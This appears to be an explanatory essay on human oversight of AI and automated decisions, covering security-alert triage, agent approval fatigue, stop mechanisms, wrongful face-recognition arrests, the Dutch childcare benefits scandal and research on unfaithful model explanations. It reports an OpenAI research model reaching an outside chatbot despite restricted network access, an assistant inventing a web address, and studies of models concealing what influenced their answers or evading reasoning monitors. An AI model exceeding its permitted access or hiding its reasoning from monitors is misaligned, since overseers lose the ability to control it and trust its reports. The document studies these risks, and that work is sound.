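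Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security centres at 17 organisations. A majority wanted language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to err towards false alarms, because an analyst can discard a false alarm but can't undo a missed intrusion. This reasoning is sound for a single alert but less convincing for a thousand alerts a day, because every extra false alarm takes time away from the real ones.

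### Sorting alerts with an AI assistant

In triage, the first look at an alert, analysts decide whether it points to a real attack and, if so, pass it to more experienced colleagues. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications and divides the work that AI can do in triage into four stages: filtering out noise, ranking the remaining alerts, linking related ones, and using a language model to add context. Filtering probably needs the closest supervision, because analysts don't see the alerts it removes unless the centre samples them.

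*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of analysts working with a language model. The researchers studied a university's security centre for 14 months, and two of them worked regular shifts there as analysts. They noticed that analysts spent only a small part of their time judging alerts and most of it copying addresses between programs, to find out which device an address belonged to and whether anyone had reported it as dangerous. They built an assistant that collected this evidence and drafted a report, but left the decision to the analyst. The assistant could look things up but could not lock an account or close a case, so a bad run only wasted some time.

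Six experienced analysts chose to use an AI tool on 108 cases between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused some or all of its text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. In 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended, usually keeping most of the evidence.

Many of the disagreements came from analysts' local knowledge. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. A service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet caused 15 of those 26. Its use might be alarming in a bank, but it is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices.

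The analysts made the assistant's verdict less serious in 34 cases and more serious in two. The published figures also imply that they accepted all 38 drafts that called an alert harmless. Those drafts may all have been right, but any attack the assistant missed would be among them. Good local knowledge and a habit of dismissing alerts would produce much the same pattern, and Banstola and colleagues had no independent assessment of the cases to distinguish between them.

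At first, the assistant reported its findings only as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts used it in only three cases in the first four weeks. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the original web pages so analysts could check findings at a glance. By the last four weeks, analysts were using it for 48% of the centre's cases, though an improved report layout may also have helped. The screenshots did not remove every risk. The assistant once named a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its sources, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from.

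Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. The estimate is rough because nobody had timed the manual work. One user closed a typical case in about 8 minutes, compared with their own estimate of about 15 minutes without the assistant. Another took about 10 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes without it. The third took about 21 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes they had given for a routine case.

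People without an analyst's experience may need a different kind of help. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool that suggests which background information to look at before judging an alert. In a small experiment, people classified 86.5% of alerts correctly with its guidance and 65.4% without. The difference was largest for false alarms, of which participants recognised 53.8% with guidance and none without. Beginners may therefore treat every alarm as real, while experienced analysts are more likely to dismiss one too readily, so a centre should test the two groups separately.

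Most analysts use general chatbots for simpler tasks. Singh and others studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months, in work cited by both Banstola and colleagues and Thurner and colleagues. The analysts mainly wanted help understanding commands and technical records, and rarely asked the model to make a serious decision.

Human oversight could weaken gradually. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of invented facts and data leaks, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager explained that when a tool works well, people start skipping reviews because it is easier, until the model is making decisions without anyone having noticed the change. The interviews don't measure how often this happens, but the practitioners' concern is consistent with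 the experiments on automation bias.

### Which actions need a person's approval?

A wrong verdict does little harm until someone acts on it. Analysts may respond to an attack by locking an account or isolating a machine, which means cutting its network connection so that an intruder can't reach other machines. Software can take either step within seconds.

Thurner and colleagues found that security staff disagreed about whether systems should respond to threats automatically. One analyst considered a mistaken account lock a small matter because an administrator can undo it the next day, while waiting gives an attacker time. Another thought automatic responses were too risky, and a manager worried about isolating a critical server by mistake. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said automation was unavoidable at that scale. He or she had already automated part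 of the response to accounts that appear to log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

These opinions are easier to reconcile if the need for approval depends on the action. The payment company might use rules like these:

| Action | Harm if the alert was false | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Look up who owns a device | Almost none | None |
| Lock one employee's account | The employee can't work until someone unlocks it | Lock at once, then review within an hour |
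| Isolate the server that processes card payments | Customers can't pay | A person on duty approves first |
| Change the rules for automatic responses | The same mistake recurs with every similar alert | Two people approve first |

The last row follows one of the interviewed analysts, who described releasing a new response plan only after at least two people had agreed. This uses scarce reviewers well, because one careful check covers every later case the plan applies to. The second row needs exceptions, because unlocking an account "the next day" doesn't help the only engineer on duty that night and would be a poor rule for a customer whose rent is due.

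Rules like these must also cover what happens if nobody answers. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a strict default that OpenAI adopted for its most capable models after a security incident in the summer of 2026. When its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing research delays work and costs money. The payment company might reasonably choose to leave its card server running if nobody answers, because a pause would stop every customer's payments, and pay for a second person on call.

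### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Reviewers can judge an alert correctly and still fail to prevent harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting on a bench at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a crisp packet. Omnilert, a system that searches the county's school camera images for guns, raised an alert. About 20 minutes later, police officers were pointing guns at him.

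Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
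| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The school system and the police had an interest in showing that their review had worked, but Maryland's inspector general for education also investigated, and The Baltimore Banner's account of that report supports the same explanation. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Anyone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the second text message, which said that staff had cancelled the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

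The human check took two minutes and produced the right answer 11 minutes before the principal's call. It failed to protect Allen because the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, although only the safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond. The others received it "for awareness", but a principal who sees what looks like a pupil with a gun is unlikely to treat the picture as background information.

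The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in the same app, and training staff twice a year. A lack of training may have contributed to the problem, since investigators found no attendance records confirming that administrators were trained before the system went live. A simple technical fix would be for the cancellation to replace the picture on the principal's screen instead of arriving as a separate message, so that the principal could no longer enlarge the picture.

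The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and movement of Allen's hand, but a company spokesperson said the lighting had made the packet look like a gun. The report found no racial bias in the alert, but Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

The Baltimore Banner also reports that the system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A low share is expected when real threats are rare, although a few of the other alerts may have correctly detected something harmless, such as a toy gun. These percentages don't measure the harm to people caught up in false alarms. Allen is in therapy and avoids the bench where the police stopped him. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector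 general also said that schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, so the last good opportunity to stop the response came before the principal's call.

### What counts as a check on a face-recognition match

Face recognition raises the same difficulty, because a search through a large collection of photographs will usually find people who resemble the suspect even if the suspect is not in the collection. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had wrongly arrested Trevis Williams that April, after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Software compared a security camera image with police photographs and returned several candidates, including Williams. Detectives put his picture in a photo line-up, and the woman picked him.

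Williams was about 20 centimetres taller and 30 kilograms heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data indicated that he had been miles away. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

People had checked the match twice, first when a detective chose the candidate and again when the witness identified him. But the witness's choice was not independent of the software, which had picked Williams because he looked like the man on the video. That resemblance also made a witness likely to pick him from a line-up. Comparing his height with the witness's description would have been a better check, since the software hadn't used his height.

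In 2024, Detroit's police settled a lawsuit over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. They agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition match, or because of a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match would be a similarly weak check if both people only compared the same two pictures.

### Approving every step of an AI agent

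An alert requires one decision from a person, while an AI agent may request permission dozens of times in an afternoon to run commands, change files or send messages. People approve nearly all of these requests, so oversight is less thorough than the number of requests suggests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Data it published a month earlier showed that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

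If most of these approval requests are harmless, reading them rarely changes what happens next, which encourages the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Each request also interrupts someone who wants the task finished, and it often consists of a technical command whose effect is hard to judge on its own.

In Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

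Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person could read every request attentively and still miss the harm. They imagine an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, because the slot is taken or the subject is minor. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students and would object to the pattern, but she could have approved each refusal without hesitation. A weekly review would reveal the pattern, but only after the students had missed their meetings.

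Speed makes approval even harder. The US retailer's AI system sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, or at least 50 a minute. An employee who spent ten seconds on each email would have needed 50 hours to approve them all, and each would have looked normal unless she compared it with the customer's order. Thousands of customers contacted the retailer afterwards. Entrepreneur repeats a second story from Teramind's Leeron Walter, about an electronics company whose agent advertised a flagship product at an 85% discount for three hours, during which more than 700 customers ordered it. Both companies are unnamed, and Teramind benefits from such stories because it sells monitoring software. The examples are plausible but don't show how common these failures are.

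### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, which moves much of the human effort to before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down the conditions under which the agent may work, the agent acts within them, and the person then inspects what it did and revises the conditions for the next round. They compare this to a manager who delegates a complex task by agreeing on goals and limits first and assessing the result later. An employee, however, already knows much of what the employer would object to and can be asked whether she has understood, so an agent needs more of these limits in writing.

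The table applies the four parts of the written conditions to the retailer's emails and to an agent that responds to attacks at the payment company.

| Part | Email agent | Security agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Tell customers about changes to their orders | Contain attacks on employees' laptops |
| Boundaries | Mention a refund only if the order system shows one | Isolate laptops, but never a payment server |
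| Considerations for unclear cases | A false notice is worse than a late one | Employees who help customers urgently need their laptops |
| Triggers for handing over to a person | More than 200 notices in an hour | More than five laptops in an hour |

With the trigger in the last row, the retailer's agent would have stopped after about four minutes. About 200 customers would have received a false notice instead of 18,000, and an employee would have had one unusual event to review instead of a stream of ordinary emails. A busy day of genuine cancellations could also reach the limit, so the retailer would have to accept an occasional unnecessary interruption.

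The agent also has to be kept within the limits. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which work best together: training the agent to respond to the conditions, building restrictions into its software, and restricting it from outside, for example by limiting what it can reach on the network. At the retailer, the mistake was in the agent's instructions, so a further instruction to be careful might not have helped. An email server capped at 200 notices would have worked however badly the employee had worded the task. The university's security assistant had this kind of restriction, since it could call only a fixed list of functions, none of which changed anything.

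Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee everything an agent might do, so they treat the conditions as a draft that improves with each inspection. After the first week, the professor could add a rule that the agent must not decline students without asking her. But the students from that week would already have lost their meetings, so the method suits tasks in which early mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. It also requires someone to keep inspecting, because a company that writes the conditions once and never reads the agent's logs would have the illusion of control that Baum and colleagues warn about.

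They also conclude that whoever sets the conditions must answer for what the agent does within the delegation, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. Answering for it means explaining and justifying it, which is different from taking the blame. At the retailer, the first questions would go to whoever allowed the agent to send unlimited emails, and not only to the employee who made a mistake in its instructions. But if a company gives an employee an agent with limits she can't change, it would be unfair to treat her as the person who set them.

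Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument for the proposal and do not report testing it. They present it as a way to supplement real-time oversight, not replace it, because the triggers have to bring in a person who can act.

### How fast a person can stop a system

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 showed that detecting a problem doesn't guarantee stopping it promptly. One of the company's research models reached an outside chatbot, although its environment was supposed to restrict internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

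*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central stop function that OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job has an identification number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, and the software then refuses all further requests from that job. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. OpenAI says the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop, and that it is working to reduce this delay to zero.

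If Control Room breaks down, no research job can get output from a model. An organisation can accept this cautious design more easily for experiments than for a service that customers depend on. OpenAI has installed Control Room across its research systems and has other ways to withdraw its public models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of 18 November, describes its safeguards as layered, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. Oversight also depends on people's tools and accounts working as intended, so these need protection too.

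The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, an alert should arrive within 30 minutes of the first sign of a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to check whether it is a false alarm. A job could therefore run for about an hour before the stop function was used, so deciding faster would save far more time than eliminating the remaining 35 seconds.

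## What can reviewers do when they cannot follow a decision?

OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is false, which is enough only if they can work out what the model was doing. Many reviewers can't do that. A decision is opaque if the reviewer can't work out the reasons for it from the information she has, and the remedy depends on what makes it opaque.

### Why decisions are opaque

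In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of machine learning. A newer cause is that some AI systems write faster than people can read.

| Cause | Example at the payment company | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone withholds information | The vendor shows a fraud score of 97 but keeps the factors secret | A contract that gives reviewers the factors |
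| The model is too complex | The model combines 400 factors, and the effect of each depends on the others | A simpler model, or checks that do not require following its reasoning |
| The reviewer lacks expertise | The screen shows "device fingerprint mismatch", and the analyst doesn't know the term | Training, plainer wording, or a colleague who knows |
| There is too much to read | An AI agent writes a 90-page report on each suspected fraud ring | Shorter reports, samples, or checks by machine |

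A company that misidentifies why its reviewers cannot follow a decision can spend a lot of money without helping them. Training cannot teach an analyst what the vendor keeps secret. If the vendor then sends her all 400 factors for every freeze, she will have too much to read.

The newest problem is volume. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe telling groups of AI agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without giving them any ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the researchers estimate they would need months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they can't know from that which unread results are wrong. They mainly lacked time, though they suspect they may also lack the ability to judge some results.

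### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A well-documented case of reviewers who could not see the grounds for a decision comes from the Netherlands, where the state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the tax authorities adopted in 2013 to find incorrect claims. Its developers had compared correct past claims with incorrect ones. The model gave each new claim points for several dozen risk factors and added them up to produce a risk score. Low-scoring claims were approved automatically. The highest-scoring claims went to an official for manual review, and the tax authorities immediately stopped paying those families.

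The official could label a family as fraudsters, but got no information about why the score was high and had to search the file without it. Amnesty International takes this from a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. One of the factors in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so an official could examine a foreign mother's claim without learning that her nationality had helped get it selected for review.

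The model included a self-learning algorithm, so its complexity may have been part of the problem. But officials did not even get a list of the factors that had added points to a claim, though the list would have fitted on one screen. Most of their difficulty probably came from withheld information, which is the easiest cause to fix.

The Dutch government objected that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. It also pointed out that the regulator had not established that officials stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty International rejects the first argument and replies to the second that the discrimination lay in the selection of families for investigation. That reply is convincing, because even a fair official could judge only the files she received.

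The authorities could demand back everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider. If they labelled parents as fraudsters and reclaimed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and those parents lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes, and marriages broke up. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The government resigned in January 2021.

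Better explanations would have prevented only some of this. Amnesty International presents the model as one cause among several. The rules were harsh, and the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to reclaim benefits whether or not the accusation was right. An official who knew the reasons for a score would still have worked under those rules. But if officials had seen "not a Dutch citizen" on their screens every day, one of them might have objected. That objection might still have been ignored, because the authorities failed to act on warnings from citizens, lawyers and whistle-blowers.

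About 69,000 people later came forward, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000 (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026). By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had also claimed compensation for further damage, such as the loss of a house or a job, and 3,300 of them had received it (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*). The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, and the responsible state secretary hopes to finish by the end of 2027 (NPO Radio 1, *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*). The state may have to pay more because a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of an affected parent in a ruling published on 25 November 2026, according to parliamentary questions by van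 Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

The compensation scheme also seems to have suffered from withheld information. Parents counted as victims if the tax authorities had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that successive state secretaries blocked the officials who assessed the claims from using records of these letters. The article cites the newspaper NRC's finding that at least 20,000 of 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. That number comes from seven unnamed sources and internal documents. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny it, but said that it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file.

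### Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

In experiments, explanations of an AI system's decisions have often made people agree with the system more without making them better at finding its errors.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether product reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. When the system explained its answers, participants were more likely to accept them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

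Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested something closer to full transparency in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some could see the model's simple formula, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the formula were better at predicting what the model would do but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded these participants.

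Medical staff did not do much better in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. Other clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could have revealed the bias. Their accuracy was 64%, and the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest when explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. It is easy to see whether a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, even if finding the path would take a long time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues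 asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but participants relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or contradicted itself.

An explanation is therefore most useful when the reviewer can check it against other information. An analyst at the payment company can't do much with "Spending pattern anomaly, weight 0.4", but she can check "This customer has never bought anything abroad" against the account history, where she may find purchases from three earlier holidays abroad and lift the freeze. The company could measure the benefit by planting the same errors in two queues, one with explanations and one without.

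### Does stated reasoning show how a model decided?

A language model's fluent explanation of its answer may not be an accurate record of how it reached that answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

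*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, gives a simpler example. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But the model had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add, so when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

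In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model said yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. They found such behaviour in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Sonnet model usually failed to mention hints, so a model can pass one test of its reasoning and fail another.

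A model's stated reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve the task without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that on such tasks, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. An AI agent's long working notes are therefore probably better evidence of how it reached a fraud score than the sentence it adds afterwards to justify the score. Companies have since replaced the models in all these experiments, so a deployer would need to repeat the tests on its own model instead of relying on the percentages.

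### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by studying a model's internal activity directly, as in the addition example. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is working better, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

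Reviewers outside the leading laboratories are unlikely to benefit soon. The payment company can't read the internal activity of a model it rents over the internet unless the vendor gives it access or runs the tools on its behalf. Even then, an analyst would be reading a translation that could be wrong, which she would also need some way to check.

### The Dutch regulator's draft

A company may struggle to meet its legal duty to explain automated decisions if nobody can reliably explain how the model made them. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on this duty on 21 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a person who asks about a decision should learn which of their data counted, how much weight each factor had, and how the data relate to the outcome.

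PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the regulator's draft sorts models by how easy they are to explain. A formula that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre is at the easy end. Larger models may need extra techniques, such as estimating how much each factor contributed or showing which changes would have reversed the decision. Opaque models are at the other end, and no technique yet seems to explain them sufficiently. An organisation must therefore determine before deploying an opaque model whether it will be able to explain the decisions.

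Asking a language model to explain itself does not show reviewers how it reached its answer. In the draft's example, a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. This is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the system produced it.

Legal commentators on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, conclude that under the draft it may be "practically impossible" to make automated decisions lawfully with an opaque language model. That is their reading, not the regulator's wording. But they also say that laws generally don't require companies to disclose source code or reconstruct every computational step, and that companies can still explain what data they used, which policies and model version applied, how they tested the model, and what human review is available.

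Most of the items on that list describe the system rather than the decision. A customer who asks why her account is frozen would learn that the company had tested its model carefully, but not what to dispute. But the EU's Court of Justice has not demanded a complete technical account, and might accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. The payment company could provide this for a fraud model with a fixed list of inputs by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. It would be much harder for a language model that reads a customer's entire correspondence, because a letter can be changed in countless ways. So "practically impossible" seems too strong for many fraud models, but it may be right for some uses of language models.

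The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 26 May, and the regulator planned to publish the final version later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. The guidance covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, which might tempt a company to add a reviewer and keep the opaque model. But a reviewer who cannot follow the model's reasoning, and has no other evidence, will find it hard to do more than approve its decisions.

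### What reviewers can check without following the reasoning

Reviewers can judge a decision they can't follow if they have other evidence. People often judge experts this way, for example when they choose a surgeon by her results.

**Outcomes across many cases.** Suppose the payment company properly reviews a random 2,400 freezes in a month and finds that 10% were wrong. Of the reviewed freezes, 240 involved customers who had recently moved to the country, and 60 of those (25%) were wrong. Among the other 2,160, 180 (about 8%) were wrong. The company now knows that its model treats newcomers badly, but not why. Gaube and colleagues also give group fairness as an example of something to monitor across many decisions. Outsiders can sometimes do this too. After months of negotiation, journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that the city of Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients,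 and showed by experiment that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. Unless the company first tests the model on old cases, such checks reveal a pattern only after it has harmed people.

Reviewers can change an irrelevant detail and check whether the decision changes. PPC Land reports that an automated system refused a loan to a Finnish man, who found out that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. To look for such effects, the payment company can replace each surname in 1,000 old cases with one that sounds foreign and run the model again. Suppose 40 decisions change, 36 of them from "leave open" to "freeze". If surnames had no systematic effect, the changes should go in both directions about equally often, and a split as uneven as 36 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

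A model can pass this test and still discriminate, because it may infer the same thing from a customer's birthplace or phone language setting. It can also pass while being consistently wrong. Some models give different answers to the same question, so the company should first run the unchanged cases twice to see how many decisions change anyway.

Reviewers can look for independent evidence on the same case. An analyst who calls the customer, or finds her flight booking, can often settle a case without understanding the score. The evidence has to come from outside the model's inputs, as Trevis Williams's height would have in the face-recognition case. A Dutch official could have asked a childcare centre whether the child attended. Gathering such evidence takes longer than reading a score, but unlike statistics about many cases, it can help the person concerned in time.

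The most complete check of this kind is machine-checked proof in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks.

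Reading the proof at one line per second for six hours a day would take nearly 800 working days. Nobody has to read it to know that the proof is correct, because a program can check it. The program is small compared with the proof and applies the same fixed rules to every line, so the result does not depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the lines.

People still have to read the statement the computer checked, because a computer can verify a flawless proof of the wrong claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention this step when discussing another AI-generated proof, about the equations of fluid flow. For a famous conjecture, the statement and its definitions are short enough for experts to examine. The certificate also doesn't explain why the theorem is true, so mathematicians who want to know why have to study the argument. A shorter version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared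 five days later and would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed.

### Why a payment company has no proof checker

A proof needs exact definitions, and fraud doesn't have one that a computer could apply to every case. Even if it did, a program could prove only that a freeze follows from the company's rules and data, not that the data are true. Whether a customer bought the television herself or a thief used her card depends on what happened in the shop. Many other business decisions depend on predictions or value judgements, such as who will do a job well and how much inconvenience to honest customers is acceptable.

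A program can check parts of these decisions, however. It can confirm that no freeze took effect on the day wages arrived, or that a refund matches an order. It could have immediately found the addition error in Deloitte's study of the university merger. If the payment company turns as many of its requirements as possible into exact rules like these, its analysts can spend their time on the remaining questions. A freeze that passes every rule may still be a mistake, and seeing that it passed could make an analyst less likely to look for the mistake.

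### Asking other models to check

Where no exact checker exists, a company can ask other AI models to criticise an output before a person judges it. The person then has to assess a specific objection, which may be much easier than finding one. In one version, two models argue for opposite answers. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. The debaters could use quotations that software had confirmed as genuine, which gave the judges some reliable evidence, but a debate about a frozen account would often lack such evidence.

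Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested criticism without debate by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several models is clearly better than using one. Small differences between systems mean little, because another AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

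The seven errors that every system missed show the limits of adding more models. If the eleven systems had made their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them would miss the same error would be the product of their individual miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015.

That is about one error in 6,500, but the models all missed the same seven in 100, because some errors are hard for every model. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. This fits the finding by Fox and colleagues that AI checkers often overlook missing facts.

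Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that two models on one public leaderboard gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An analyst who sees three models agree on a freeze may therefore have little more evidence than if she had asked one, particularly if all three read the same faulty data.

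The critics also give reviewers more to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. At a minute per comment, a person would need about six hours to read those on one paper. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms. The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, though some of its other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers.

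The payment company could reduce these problems by choosing critics from different suppliers and giving at least one of them information that the fraud model did not have. It could also require every objection to cite a record that the analyst can open, and give critics a list of what a complete case file must contain, so that they look for omissions. A correct objection doesn't help if the analyst ignores it, so the company would then need to plant errors and count how many she catches with the critics' help.

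### Using a simpler model, or not automating

A company can also avoid much of the difficulty by using a model that its reviewers can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards can misrepresent what a complex model does, and that a simple model is often about as accurate when the data are well organised. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts.

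Complex models have a larger advantage with images and free text, and possibly with fraud patterns that change every week. Simple rules are also easier for thieves to learn, so they can stay just below the limit. A simple model can also be unfair. For example, it can use whether someone has Dutch citizenship as a factor, although a reviewer who can see that factor can at least object to it.

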